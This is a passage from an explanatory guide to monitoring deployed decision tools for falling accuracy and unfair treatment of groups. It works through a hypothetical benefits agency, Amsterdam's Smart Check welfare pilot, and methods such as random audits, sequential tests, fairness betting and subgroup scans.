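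*Counterfactual model testing* reproduces both kinds of change on old cases with known answers. Suppose the agency's logs show that incomes now arrive as monthly figures. Engineers take several thousand reviewed files from the reference period and divide the incomes by twelve. They weight the files so that the mix of regions and household sizes, which the fault does not affect, matches current applicants. Then they run the tool on the altered files. If 55% of those applicants were entitled, and the tool approves 95% of them and 84% of the others, its accuracy is

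$$0.55 \times 0.95 + 0.45 \times 0.16 \approx 59\%.$$

The engineers get this figure the same day. They can also repair one fault at a time in the altered files to see which repair would help most.

Leest and colleagues tested the method by adding faults to real data. With missing values in 12 benchmark datasets, its estimates of accuracy were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 3.4 for assuming that accuracy had not changed. For music subscribers, the errors were 3.0 points for the method and 13.5 for assuming no change. But assuming no change gave a better estimate of the F1 score of a model that predicts loan defaults.

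In these tests the researchers gave the method a list of the faults they had added. When they added four at once and listed only some of them, the estimates got worse. They also followed the subscriber model through 12 weeks in which labels took 37 days to arrive. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. The added faults did not cause the fall, and Leest and colleagues could not identify what did. But the method was useful for choosing repairs. In week 6 a failed match affected many users, but fixing it would have gained little. A fault in the payment data looked smaller but mattered more.

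The method can reproduce only changes that somebody has noticed, and an unnoticed change in how cases relate to answers does not show up in the logs. A change in the law is one of the easier changes to reproduce, because the agency can decide its old files again under the new income limit and compare the tool's decisions with those answers.

### Paying for the right answers

The agency can avoid most of these assumptions by having caseworkers fully review a random sample of applications. The formula for the standard error is the same as for the approval rate, with accuracy in place of $p$.

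| Files reviewed | Standard error at 90% accuracy | At the agency's 72.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 4.5 points |
| 400 | 1.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,600 | 0.75 points | 1.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |

The total number of applications hardly matters, so a small office needs almost as large a sample as a national agency.

Suppose the agency reviews 20 random files a day, or 1% of applications. After 20 days it has 400 files, and the fall in accuracy from 72.5% to 64.5% under the new income limit is 3.6 standard errors. A CUSUM chart of the daily results can detect the fall sooner. With $k = 0.4$ and $h = 5$, the chart would need about 12 days of results to raise an alarm, and would raise a false alarm about every 400 days. But each review takes a month, so the alarm would come about six weeks after the law changed. By then the tool would have made about 6,700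 more wrong decisions than at its old accuracy. Reviewing 40 files a day would bring the alarm forward by about five days, and halving the time a review takes would bring it forward by 15.

The sample has to include refusals, or it will suffer from selective labels. The reviewers also should not see the tool's decision. If seeing it led them to overlook half of the tool's errors, the measured accuracy would be 86% instead of 72.5%.

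Random audits work at the agency because a caseworker can still establish whether a refused applicant was entitled. Reviewing a refused loan application, however, cannot establish whether the borrower would have repaid. To find out, a lender would have to lend to a few randomly chosen people whom its model rejects, and accept the losses.

Sampling more heavily from the most informative files gives a more precise estimate of accuracy for the same number of reviews. Decisions in the agency's middle score bands are right 62.5% of the time and those in the outer bands 87.5%, so reviewing a middle-band file provides more information. The best split of 400 files is about 275 from the middle bands and 125 from the outer ones. The agency then computes accuracy in each part and weights the results by 60% and 40%, the true shares of applications. The resulting estimate is as precise as one from about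 446 randomly chosen files, which is a modest gain. The gain is larger where errors are rare and someone can predict where they occur.

Active selection has risks. If the agency averages the 400 results without the weights, it will get the wrong figure, 70.3%. And if it stops reviewing confident decisions entirely, it will not be able to tell when a new law has made those decisions wrong.

Dolin and colleagues propose using labels in stages. A hospital would first test whether its data had changed, then test whether accuracy had fallen, and finally identify the affected patients so that it could collect labels for them. This is far more systematic than the occasional manual checks by clinicians that they describe as common. But if the first test uses only unlabelled data, it will never trigger the second after a change like the new income limit. Their test for concept drift requires labels,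 and they list the shortage of labels as an open problem at every stage. A small random audit that runs all the time, whatever the other monitors show, would provide labels for detecting such changes.

### Testing accuracy as labels arrive

Audit results come in gradually, and staff will look at them before the sample is complete. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give a test that allows this. It computes an upper bound on the error rate in the reference period and a lower bound on the average error rate since release. It raises an alarm when

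$$\text{lower bound now} > \text{upper bound then} + \text{tolerance}.$$

The lower bound is a confidence sequence, so the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level. This guarantee holds even if the labels arrive late or in batches and the data keep drifting.

The tolerance lets the test ignore harmless shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas fed altered images of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones, and tested whether its error rate had risen by ten percentage points. Some obvious alterations reduced accuracy only slightly. Moving the digit within the image, arguably the least disturbing change to a human eye, was the only alteration that consistently reduced accuracy severely. A monitor that checked only the inputs could easily have misjudged which changes were most harmful.

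The longer the test runs, the more slowly it detects a new rise in errors, because it tracks an average over the whole time since release. Suppose the agency tolerates a three-point rise in the error rate, and the rate rises by eight points after 200 good days. The average will take another 120 days to exceed the tolerance, even with unlimited labels. To avoid this, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time point, much as an e-detector starts a new bet every day, and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, give a related method whose expected delay is shorter for more harmful shifts.

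The agency can also combine a few caseworker labels with many cheaper ones from a language model. Suppose the language model checks every decision the tool made over 20 days and marks 20% of them wrong. Caseworkers have reviewed 400 of the same applications. Among these, the language model marked 21% wrong and the caseworkers 29%, so the language model underestimates the error rate by eight points. The corrected estimate is $20 + (29 - 21) = 28\%$. If the two agree on 90% of the reviewed files, the standard error is about 1.5 points, compared with 2.3 for the caseworkers' results alone. Getting the same precision from caseworker reviews alone would take about 870 reviews.

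The correction keeps the estimate right on average even if the language model judges poorly, although it then saves few labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds this estimate into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. In the paper's experiments, the monitor received one real label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. As the researchers added noise to photographs, a classifier's average error passed the limit at step 600. The monitor that used both real labels and unlabelled cases raised an alarm at about step 760, and the one that used only real labels did so at about step 800. A monitor without real labels raised no alarm.

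They also monitored a small language model that answered exam-style questions. Its average error passed the limit at step 280, after the questions became harder. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor that used only real labels did so at about step 530. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the alarm came at step 450 on average, compared with step 509 for a much smaller model. These gains are modest, and by default the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is more than many organisations would accept. But the guarantee holds however good or bad the judge is, whereas every monitor without labels depends on some assumption that it cannot check.

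### When the decision changes the answer

Even a complete set of labels can mislead if people act on the predictions. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would become seriously ill without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of the illnesses. The records now show that only 30 fell ill, so the share of correct warnings appears to be 30% instead of 60%. A monitor would show the model failing, when in fact the treatment had worked. If the hospital then retrained the model on these records, the new version would underestimate how likely such patients are to fall ill without treatment.

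The opposite error can occur when a refused loan pushes a struggling firm into bankruptcy, which then makes the refusal seem correct.

Researchers call this effect *performativity*. The hospital needs to know what would have happened without the warning, which accuracy figures do not show. It could withhold warnings from a few randomly chosen patients, but this would often be unethical. It could instead record each patient's treatment and estimate the untreated outcome from comparable patients, but this works only if the records include everything that influenced the doctors' choices. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Jean Feng et al., 2024) takes a causal approach. Nguyen and colleagues, who cite it, point out that the true causal relationships are usually unknown.

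The benefits agency is in a better position because the tool's decision does not change whether someone was entitled on the day they applied, so a later review can still establish this. But the decision can affect who applies next. If people who are wrongly refused tell others in the same situation not to bother, fewer people in that situation will apply. The tool will then make fewer of these mistakes, and its measured accuracy will rise.

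## How are outcomes compared across known groups of people?

Overall accuracy and the overall approval rate can hide harm to a small group. If the agency records who belongs to group B, it can compare outcomes directly and see, for example, that the group's approval rate fell from 54% to 44% while everyone else's stayed the same.

### Four measures of a gap

The *rate difference* is group B's approval rate minus everyone else's, and the *rate ratio* is group B's rate divided by everyone else's. The *concentration ratio* is a group's share of a given output divided by its share of all cases. Group B makes up 10% of applicants but normally receives 92 of the 800 daily refusals, or 11.5%, so its concentration ratio among refusals is 1.15.

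| Measure | Reference period | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Group B's approvals | 108 of 200 (54%) | 88 of 200 (44%) |
| Everyone else's approvals | 1,092 of 1,800 (60.7%) | 1,092 of 1,800 (60.7%) |
| Overall approval rate | 60% | 59% |
| Rate difference | −6.7 points | −16.7 points |
| Rate ratio | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Concentration ratio among refusals | 1.15 | 1.37 |

The agency can compute everything in the table the same evening, because it needs only each applicant's group and decision. An *error-rate gap* is the difference between groups in how often the tool makes a particular mistake, such as refusing someone who is entitled. Computing it also requires labels. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) uses the common research names for these measures: demographic parity for the rate difference, disparate impact for the rate ratio, and equal opportunity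 for the difference in approval rates among people who deserve approval.

The best-known limit on the rate ratio is the US *four-fifths rule*, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring. Under their guidelines, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. For group B, the limit is an approval rate of 48.5%. The rule does not account for chance. In a window with only 20 applicants from group B, their approval rate would fall below the limit more than a quarter of the time even if nothing had changed.

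The rate ratio also depends on which outcome the agency counts. If a tool approves 98% of one group and 99.5% of everyone else, it refuses the first group four times as often, even though the ratio of approval rates is 0.98, which is close to 1.

The concentration ratio equals the group's refusal rate divided by the overall refusal rate, here 46% divided by 40%. Because the overall rate includes the group itself, the measure becomes less sensitive as the group grows. A group that makes up 80% of applicants cannot have a ratio above 1.25, even if it receives every refusal.

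Measuring differences in error rates between groups requires more reviewed files than a general audit provides. Of the 400 files that the agency reviews in 20 days, about 40 come from group B. If half of those applicants are entitled and the tool approved 80% of them, the standard error of that rate is about nine percentage points. Reviewing 200 files from group B would reduce it to four points. The agency should therefore sample small groups more heavily and correct for the oversampling when it calculates overall accuracy.

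### Gaps without unfairness, and unfairness without a gap

Group B's lower approval rate has at least two possible explanations. Suppose that in both groups, as in the earlier example, the tool approves 80% of entitled applicants and 36% of the others. An approval rate of 54% then means that about 41% of group B are entitled, compared with 56% of everyone else, perhaps because more people in group B have incomes just above the limit. But the tool would also approve 54% of group B if 56% of them were entitled and it approved only 68% of those, while still approving 36% of the others. The decisions look the same in both cases, so distinguishing between them requires reviewed files.

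A stable ratio is equally weak evidence of fairness. If a factory whose workers mostly belong to group B closes, the share of the group that is entitled might rise from 41% to 60%. A tool that worked as before would then approve about 62% of the group. If the tool still approves only 54%, the rate ratio stays at 0.89 even though the tool refuses many people it should approve.

### Comparing a group with its own past

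The rate ratio compares group B's approval rate with other people's, while a chart of group B's own rate compares it with its past. If everyone's approval rate falls by the same proportion, only the chart shows it. A long-standing gap between group B and other people shows up only in the ratio.

| What happens | Group B | Everyone else | Change from group B's past | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
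| Only group B's rate falls | 44% | 60.7% | −10 points | 0.73 |
| Everyone's rate falls by a sixth | 45% | 50.6% | −9 points | 0.89 |
| Only the others' rate rises | 54% | 70% | None | 0.77 |
| The usual gap persists | 54% | 60.7% | None | 0.89 |

Group B has 200 cases a day, so the standard error of its daily approval rate is 3.5 percentage points. A ten-point fall is 2.8 standard errors after one day and 4.0 after two. A chart of the group's daily rate with three-sigma limits would raise an alarm after two or three days on average, while the same chart for all applicants would take about 53 days.

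The agency can also subtract the change in everyone else's rate from the change in group B's. This removes weekday effects and anything else that moves both rates by the same amount. The comparison loses little precision because the rate for the other 1,800 applicants is fairly exact, and group B's relative fall is still 2.7 standard errors after one day. If the alarm sounds, the next step is to check whether the mix of renewals and first-time applications within group B has changed.

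### Small groups

One of the agency's offices might see only ten applicants from group B a day. At that rate, a ten-point fall would take about 22 days to reach three standard errors. The office can use a longer window, or the agency can pool data from several offices, but pooling can hide a fault that affects only one of them. Merging two small groups is riskier, because a rise in one can cancel a fall in the other.

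Another option is to pull an unstable rate toward an expected value. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, include this in a monitoring tool for fairness. A common formula is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{x + kp}{n + k},$$

where $x$ of $n$ applicants received approval, $p$ is the expected rate, and $k$ is the number of imaginary past cases that the expectation is worth. If the office approves four of ten applicants, the raw rate is 40%. With $p = 0.54$ and $k = 50$, the smoothed rate is 52%. Smoothing prevents many false alarms, but it also shrinks real falls. If the office used the overall approval rate of 60% as the expected value, it would make every small group look more like the average and so hide the disparities it was looking for.

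Giving an interval avoids this problem by showing how imprecise the estimate is. For four approvals out of ten, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 17% to 69%. For group B as a whole, the interval for the rate ratio runs from about 0.62 to 0.85 after one day at the lower rate, so the ratio could still be above four-fifths. After five days, it runs from 0.67 to 0.78, which is entirely below four-fifths.

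### Monitors that update after every decision

Researchers in runtime verification, the field of computer science that checks software while it runs, have built monitors that give such intervals continuously. Henzinger and colleagues treat the decision-maker as a source of events with unknown inner workings. After each event, their monitor outputs an interval for the chosen fairness measure, with a confidence level. In their experiments on bank loans and college admissions, each update took less than a millisecond.

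A *pointwise sound* monitor gives an ordinary confidence interval after each event, and a *uniformly sound* monitor gives a confidence sequence. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, note that a pointwise sound monitor will almost certainly be wrong at least once if it runs forever. An agency that checks every morning therefore needs a uniformly sound monitor.

Cano and colleagues also distinguish a system's average fairness so far from its current fairness. After 200 days at 54% and 20 days at 44%, group B's average approval rate is still 53.1%, which would not raise concern about the recent drop. Estimating the current rate requires an assumption about how fast it can change. Long-run fairness is even harder to assess, because a system could treat a group one way until some arbitrary day and the opposite way from then on. No monitor can establish that a system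 will be fair in the long run without assumptions about that system.

The guarantees from Henzinger and colleagues assume that the system behaves like a Markov chain, in which the next event depends only on the current state. They need more assumptions when the monitor has data on a loan applicant's group and the bank's decision but not the credit score. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (2023) addresses such cases. The 2025 framework requires that the system has run long enough to settle into a steady pattern, and that someone knows a limit on how long settling takes. A benefits agency's system may never meet these conditions if the agency's rules change every year.

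Decisions can also change the groups. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank that lends to eligible people from two groups at equal rates, which seems fair. If more people in the poorer group then default, their credit scores fall, and the gap between the groups widens. The monitor records each applicant's group and score, the bank's decision, and whether the borrower repaid. It also needs a rule for how each event changes a group's average score. For example, if a repayment adds one point to a person's score, it raises the average of a group of $N$ people by $1/N$. With this rule, the monitor can combine observations from different times to estimate the current gap.

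The researchers tested this on simulated lending and on a simulated system that sends inspectors to different places. In practice, the rule is the difficult part, because nobody at the agency knows how many people in group B stop applying after a neighbour is refused. But the agency can at least chart group B's share of applications, and a drop from 10% to 8% would prompt someone to ask why.

The FairMon tool checks real records against a condition the user writes, such as a difference of more than ten points between two groups' approval rates. The condition takes one line and closely follows the mathematical definition. The tool then plots the rates and marks each violation. Baumeister and colleagues applied it to a public EU database in which large platforms must explain their moderation decisions. In December 2025, the Google Play Store automated more than 90% of its moderation decisions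 on Italian and English content. For German, the share often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that some languages may have too few fluent human moderators. The records show who or what made each decision but not whether it was right, so the difference is worth investigating but isn't evidence of worse treatment.

Fairness monitoring has had less attention than other kinds. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 publications and found that methods for tracking performance and drift were more mature than those for fairness and other aspects of responsible use.

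### Betting on a gap

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, turn the comparison of groups into a bet like those described for the approval rate. An auditor starts with one euro and pairs each applicant from group B with someone from outside it. Let $Y^B_t$ and $Y^O_t$ be 1 if the tool approves that person and 0 if it refuses. After pair $t$, the stake is

$$K_t = K_{t-1}\left[1 + \lambda_t\,(Y^O_t - Y^B_t)\right].$$

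If $\lambda_t = 0.1$, the stake grows by 10% when the tool approves the outsider and refuses the person from group B. It shrinks by 10% in the opposite case and stays the same when both get the same decision. If the two groups have equal approval rates, the bet is fair, and the auditor can use the same 20-euro threshold as before. The procedure starts with $\lambda = 0$ and adjusts this value using only earlier results. The value can become negative, which means the auditor is betting that group B is approved more often.

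The agency should not bet against exact equality, because its usual gap of 6.7 points would push the stake past 20 euros within days even though nothing had changed. Chugg and colleagues instead allow a tolerance $\epsilon$. They split the stake between two bets, one for each direction, subtract $\epsilon$ from each difference, and raise an alarm when either bet has grown 40-fold. With a tolerance of ten points and the best possible $\lambda$ from the start, the agency would detect the new gap of 16.7 points in about four days. In practice it would take longer, because the procedure has to learn $\lambda$. Comparing each person from group B with the average of nine others, instead of one, would cut the ideal time to a little over two days.

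The waiting time depends mostly on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance. Halving that distance makes the wait at least four times as long, so a tolerance just below the gap that worries the agency would make the monitor very slow.

Chugg and colleagues tried the betting method on credit, census and health insurance data. They compared it with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to see how large a gap chance alone produces. Repeating the permutation test on each new batch without a correction produced far too many false alarms. A correction that halved the permitted error with every batch mostly fixed this but delayed detection. At a given rate of false alarms, betting almost always detected a gap fastest. The researchers also replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. Betting kept its false alarms within the limit, while even the corrected permutation test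 sometimes exceeded it.

The method also works if auditors sample some regions more heavily than others, provided they know or can estimate by how much, but it then detects gaps more slowly. It is not guaranteed to detect a temporary gap.

### When nobody has recorded the group

All these comparisons require data on who belongs to which group. Many organisations do not record ethnicity or religion, sometimes because the law restricts it. One response is to search for affected groups without naming them in advance, as *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) does. Another is to infer membership from names and addresses.

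Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a widely used method, estimates the probability that a person belongs to a group by combining census figures for surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose half of the people with an applicant's surname belong to group B, so the odds are 1 to 1. If members of group B are three times as likely as other people to live in the applicant's district, the odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The calculation assumes that surname and district are unrelated within each group. Marriage, adoption and migration make surnames a less reliable indicator of group membership.

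Even random mistakes in inferring group membership make a disparity look smaller. If the agency's software recognises 140 of the 200 daily applicants from group B and wrongly adds 90 of the other 1,800, nearly two-fifths of the people it places in group B are not in group B.

| | True group B | Inferred group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate before the fall | 54% | 56.6% |
| Approval rate after the fall | 44% | 50.5% |
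| Rate ratio before | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Rate ratio after | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The inferred ratio stays above four-fifths, although the true ratio is well below it. Detecting the fall with the same confidence also takes more than twice as many cases.

Mistakes in identifying group members are worse when they are related to the decision. The software may recognise members of group B most easily in poor districts where they are concentrated, and poorer applicants are more often entitled. If the tool approves 60% of the members whom the software recognises and 40% of those it misses, group B's true approval rate is still 54%, but the inferred group's rate is 60.3%, so the monitor no longer shows the disparity.

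The agency could invite a random sample of applicants to state their group and use the answers to estimate how often the software is wrong. It would need to check whether the errors differ between approved and refused applicants, and repeat the survey from time to time because people move and populations change. The estimate would still be uncertain, since those who decline to answer may differ from those who agree.

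### Amsterdam's pilot

Amsterdam could compare groups because it had records of nationality, gender and age. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained its model, Smart Check, on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. The city excluded gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

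Lighthouse Reports calculated four fairness measures for the original model:

| Share of applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the last. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones were labelled as meriting investigation. Because these shares differ, only a model that never wrongly flagged anyone could have made all four measures equal. For example, if a model caught half of the cases that merited investigation in each group and wrongly flagged 30% of the rest, 29% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants would be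 wrong, compared with 40% of its flags on Dutch applicants.

The city chose to equalise the share of all people in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that each group would carry the same burden of needless investigations. This share is easier to compute than the share wrongly flagged among people who did not merit investigation, because the city only has to check the flagged applications. The second measure also requires labels for applications that the model let through.

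To reduce the gap, the city changed the weights of its training cases. Among applications that had merited investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones, and it did the reverse among the rest. This nearly closed the gap it was aiming at. But the difference in how often flags were wrong grew, and so did the model's tendency to wrongly flag full-time parents. The bias then changed again in live use:

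| Stage | Nationality | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the model | Dutch nationals wrongly flagged more often | Women wrongly flagged more often |
| Original model, tested on applications from 2021–22 | Non-Dutch 30% more often; non-Western almost twice as often as Western | Men 14% more often |
| Reweighted model, in testing | Nearly equal | Men still more often |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch nationals more often | Women 22% more often |

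The pilot's biases ran in the same direction as the caseworkers', but neither Lighthouse Reports nor the Pulitzer Center establishes a connection.

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, and the published accounts don't include confidence intervals for its results. If half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of men and 18.3% of women, the 22% gap would have a rough 95% interval of 2% *fewer* wrong flags for women to 52% more. The reversal might therefore have been partly chance, at least for gender. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. Some of the team wanted to continue for another 12 months. With four times as many applications, the interval would have narrowed to between 9% and 36% more wrong flags for women, if the gap had stayed the same. But during a longer pilot,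 investigators would have kept demanding bank statements from people who had done nothing wrong, and perhaps visiting their homes.

The accounts also disagree about the pilot. It ran from April to July 2023 according to the Algorithm Register, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The Pulitzer Center's article states that a human reviewed the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the old screening. If the Pulitzer Center is right, the city could have compared the reviewer's results with the model's after all.

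In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts argues that people can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred. Amsterdam's experience supports this. The city spent an estimated €500,000 on development and €35,000 on consultants, then returned to screening by caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals.

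## How are affected groups found when nobody has named them in advance?

The agency can compare group B with everyone else because it records who belongs to group B. But a fault may affect people nobody has thought of as a group, such as tenants over 60 who apply through a phone app. Researchers use the term *intersectional fairness* for comparisons across such combinations of attributes. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) gives the example of white women older than 60.

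The main difficulty is the number of combinations. Suppose the agency records five attributes of each application: the regional office, the language of the form, the device, the type of household and the applicant's age band. Each has four possible values. To define a group, the agency either picks one value for each attribute or leaves that attribute open, which gives $5^5 - 1 = 3{,}124$ groups, excluding the group of all applicants. If the agency tested each group at the 5% level on a month of data, it could expect about 156 false findings even if nothing was wrong.

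Letting a group include several values of an attribute, such as "the northern or eastern office", creates far more groups. Each attribute then allows 15 choices, so five attributes allow $15^5$, or about 760,000 groups. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016) counts about a million for only four attributes with five values each.

### A fault that affects one combination

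Suppose an update to the agency's phone app garbles incomes when people fill in the form in the country's second language. A fifth of applicants use the app and a fifth use the second language, but only 2% do both. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the tool normally approves 60% of each group. After two days, the records look like this:

| Group | Applications | Approved | Approval rate | Standard errors below 60% |
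|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4,000 | 2,376 | 59.4% | 0.8 |
| App users | 800 | 456 | 57% | 1.7 |
| Second-language applicants | 800 | 456 | 57% | 1.7 |
| Second-language app users | 80 | 24 | 30% | 5.5 |

Charts for each device and each language would show nothing unusual, although the approval rate has halved for people with one particular combination of device and language. A Bonferroni correction for 3,124 groups requires a gap of about 4.3 standard errors. The gap for this combination typically reaches 3.9 standard errors after one day and 5.5 after two, so a search through all the groups would find it on the second day.

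Checking attributes one at a time can miss an affected group. In *Looking for Trouble*, Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis created 50,000 artificial cases with ten random yes-or-no attributes, and added errors only where the first three attributes all had the same value. Individually, those three attributes seemed less connected to the errors than some of the unrelated ones.

### Scoring groups and judging the highest score

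A *scan statistic* is the highest score that a search finds among all candidate groups. Zhang and Neill use one in their *bias scan*, which looks for groups whose predicted probabilities are too high or too low. For case $i$, let $p_i$ be the predicted probability and let $y_i$ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The scan supposes that the true odds in group $S$ are $q$ times the predicted odds. It then measures how much better the best value of $q$ explains the outcomes than $q = 1$ does:

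$$\text{score}(S) = \max_q \left[\ln q \sum_{i \in S} y_i - \sum_{i \in S} \ln(1 - p_i + q\,p_i)\right].$$

The agency can adapt this to look for changes in approvals by setting $y_i$ to the tool's decision and $p_i$ to the chance of approval that a similar application had in the reference period. In the example, second-language app users score 14.7, all app users 1.5, and everyone together 0.3.

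The scan searches one attribute at a time, holding the others fixed and finding the set of values that gives the highest score. It keeps going through the attributes until the score stops improving. An attribute with 20 values has more than a million possible sets, but the scan needs to check only about 40. For a given $q$, each value adds its own amount to the score, so the best set contains exactly the values that add a positive amount. That set can change only at a $q$ where one value's contribution changes sign, and each value has at most two such points. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) describes this shortcut for a later version of the scan. Because the scan improves one attribute at a time, it can still miss the best combination.

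The highest of many scores will look high even when nothing is wrong. Zhang and Neill therefore simulate outcomes assuming every prediction is correct, run the whole search on each simulated dataset, and record the top score. If four of 999 simulations had a top score of 14.7 or more, the agency's p-value would be $(4+1)/1000$, or 0.5%. This comparison accounts for the number of groups and, unlike a Bonferroni correction, for how much they overlap. But it relies on the $p_i$ being right. If they did not account for the day of the week, an ordinary weekend could look like a fault.

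In tests on artificial data, Zhang and Neill added bias to 100 cases and compared the scan with lasso regression, a standard way to pick out the few combinations of attributes that best explain a model's errors. They set both methods to give false alarms 5% of the time. Lasso did better when all the bias was in one combination of two or three attributes. When Zhang and Neill spread the bias across several related combinations, the scan detected it about 60% of the time and lasso about 25%.

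Zhang and Neill also scanned 6,172 records from COMPAS, a US system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Earlier analyses had focused on race, but the scan found no significant bias along racial lines. After they adjusted for previous offences, it found that men under 25 reoffended more often than predicted (60%, against a predicted 50%). It also found a group of 202 women charged with minor offences who reoffended less often than predicted (21%, against a predicted 38%). The group includes only those with risk scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. This odd set of scores suggests that the search partly fitted random variation, although the result was significant at the 5% level.

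### Searching from simple groups to complex ones

*Slice finding* looks for groups that people can describe in a few words. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents Slice Finder, a tool that starts with groups defined by one condition, such as "uses the app". It compares the model's average loss, a measure of its error, inside and outside each group. It reports a group if the difference is both statistically significant and large compared with the spread of individual losses. Then it adds a second condition to the groups it has not reported, and so on.

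Slice Finder does not search for smaller groups within a group it has already reported. This keeps the list short, but it can hide which people are actually affected. If the tool reported all app users, its results would never show that only those using the second language were affected. Short lists can also be repetitive. On US census data, where the model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, the top three groups reported were married people, husbands and wives.

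Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, rank groups by a score that balances error against size. If a group contains $|S|$ of the $n$ cases and its average error is $r$ times the overall average, then

$$\text{score} = \alpha\,(r - 1) - (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|} - 1\right).$$

SliceLine's search is exact, so it always finds the highest-scoring groups among those it covers. It doesn't have to check every group, because adding a condition can never increase a group's size or total error. SliceLine uses these limits to calculate the highest score that a group, or any narrower group inside it, could reach, and skips them all if that score is too low. It searched 32,561 census records for groups with up to three conditions in 5.6 seconds. On a cluster of computers, it searched 192 million advertising records in under 45 minutes.

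Whether SliceLine finds a small group at all can depend on the weight $\alpha$. Suppose the agency counts refusals as errors. Second-language app users have a refusal rate of 70%, which is 1.72 times the overall rate. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the weight in most of Sagadeeva and Boehm's experiments, the group scores −1.8, so SliceLine leaves it out because it reports only groups with positive scores. To score above zero at that weight, a group this small would need a refusal rate 3.6 times the overall rate, which is impossible because it would exceed 100%. At $\alpha = 0.99$, the group scores 0.23 and would appear in the results.

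Pastor and colleagues avoid this problem with DivExplorer, which calculates the error rate of every group above a minimum size. In the COMPAS data, 8.8% of all defendants who did not reoffend were wrongly classed as high risk. The figure was 30.8% for African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three previous offences. This does not contradict the bias scan, which tests whether predicted risks match outcomes. Even when predicted risks match outcomes, false-positive rates can differ between groups because the groups reoffend at different rates.

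DivExplorer also estimates how much each attribute contributes to a group's result, using *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It averages the effect of adding an attribute over every order in which the attributes can be added. At the agency, the app lowers the approval rate by 3 points when added first and by 27 when added after the second language, so it contributes 15 points, as does the language. For the COMPAS group, previous offences contributed most, followed by race, while sex contributed little.

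### Trees that split where the outputs changed

Another approach is to fit a *decision tree*, which repeatedly divides cases in two, to the difference between current and past outputs. If the provider can still run the old model, the agency can score the same applications with both versions and subtract the old score from the new one. Otherwise it can take the current decision on each application and subtract the chance that the application would have been approved in the reference period. The tree then splits the applications where the average difference varies most between the two resulting groups.

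Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, adapts a method that psychologists use to find exam questions that are unfair to some test-takers. It normally measures the gap between predictions and correct answers, but the same calculation works for a change in outputs. To test for an effect of age, it sorts the $n$ cases by age and adds up each case's difference $R_i$ from the youngest to the oldest, after subtracting the average $\bar{R}$:

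$$W_k = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} (R_i - \bar{R}),$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences. If age does not matter, the sum stays close to zero. If the tool has started refusing older people more often, the sum moves away from zero and turns back at the age where the change begins. The 5% limit is 1.358 in either direction. With 4,000 applications, a fall of about 6.6 points in the approval rate of the oldest fifth would reach it. This is a single test for every possible cut-off age, so nobody has to choose age bands in advance.

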